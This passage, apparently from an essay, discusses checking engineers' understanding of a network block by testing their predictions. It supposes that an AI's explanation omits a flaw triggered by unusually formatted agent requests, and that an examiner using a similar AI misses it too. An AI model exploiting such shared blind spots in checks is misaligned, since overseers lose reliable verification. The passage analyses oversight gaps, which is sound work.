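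The best reply is that the source of an engineer's explanation doesn't matter if his predictions are right. If he says the block will refuse a connection, the examiner can run the case to check. A wrong explanation should eventually produce a wrong prediction, and purpose-built explanation tools may help engineers make more correct predictions.

Testing an engineer's predictions works best for ordinary cases. Suppose the network block has a flaw that appears only when an agent sends a request in an unusual format, and the AI's explanation omits it. The engineer's ten predictions could all be correct because the examiner, who may have used a similar AI to write the questions, didn't think of that format either. The engineer would pass, and the leader could honestly sign a certificate saying that the engineer understands the block.
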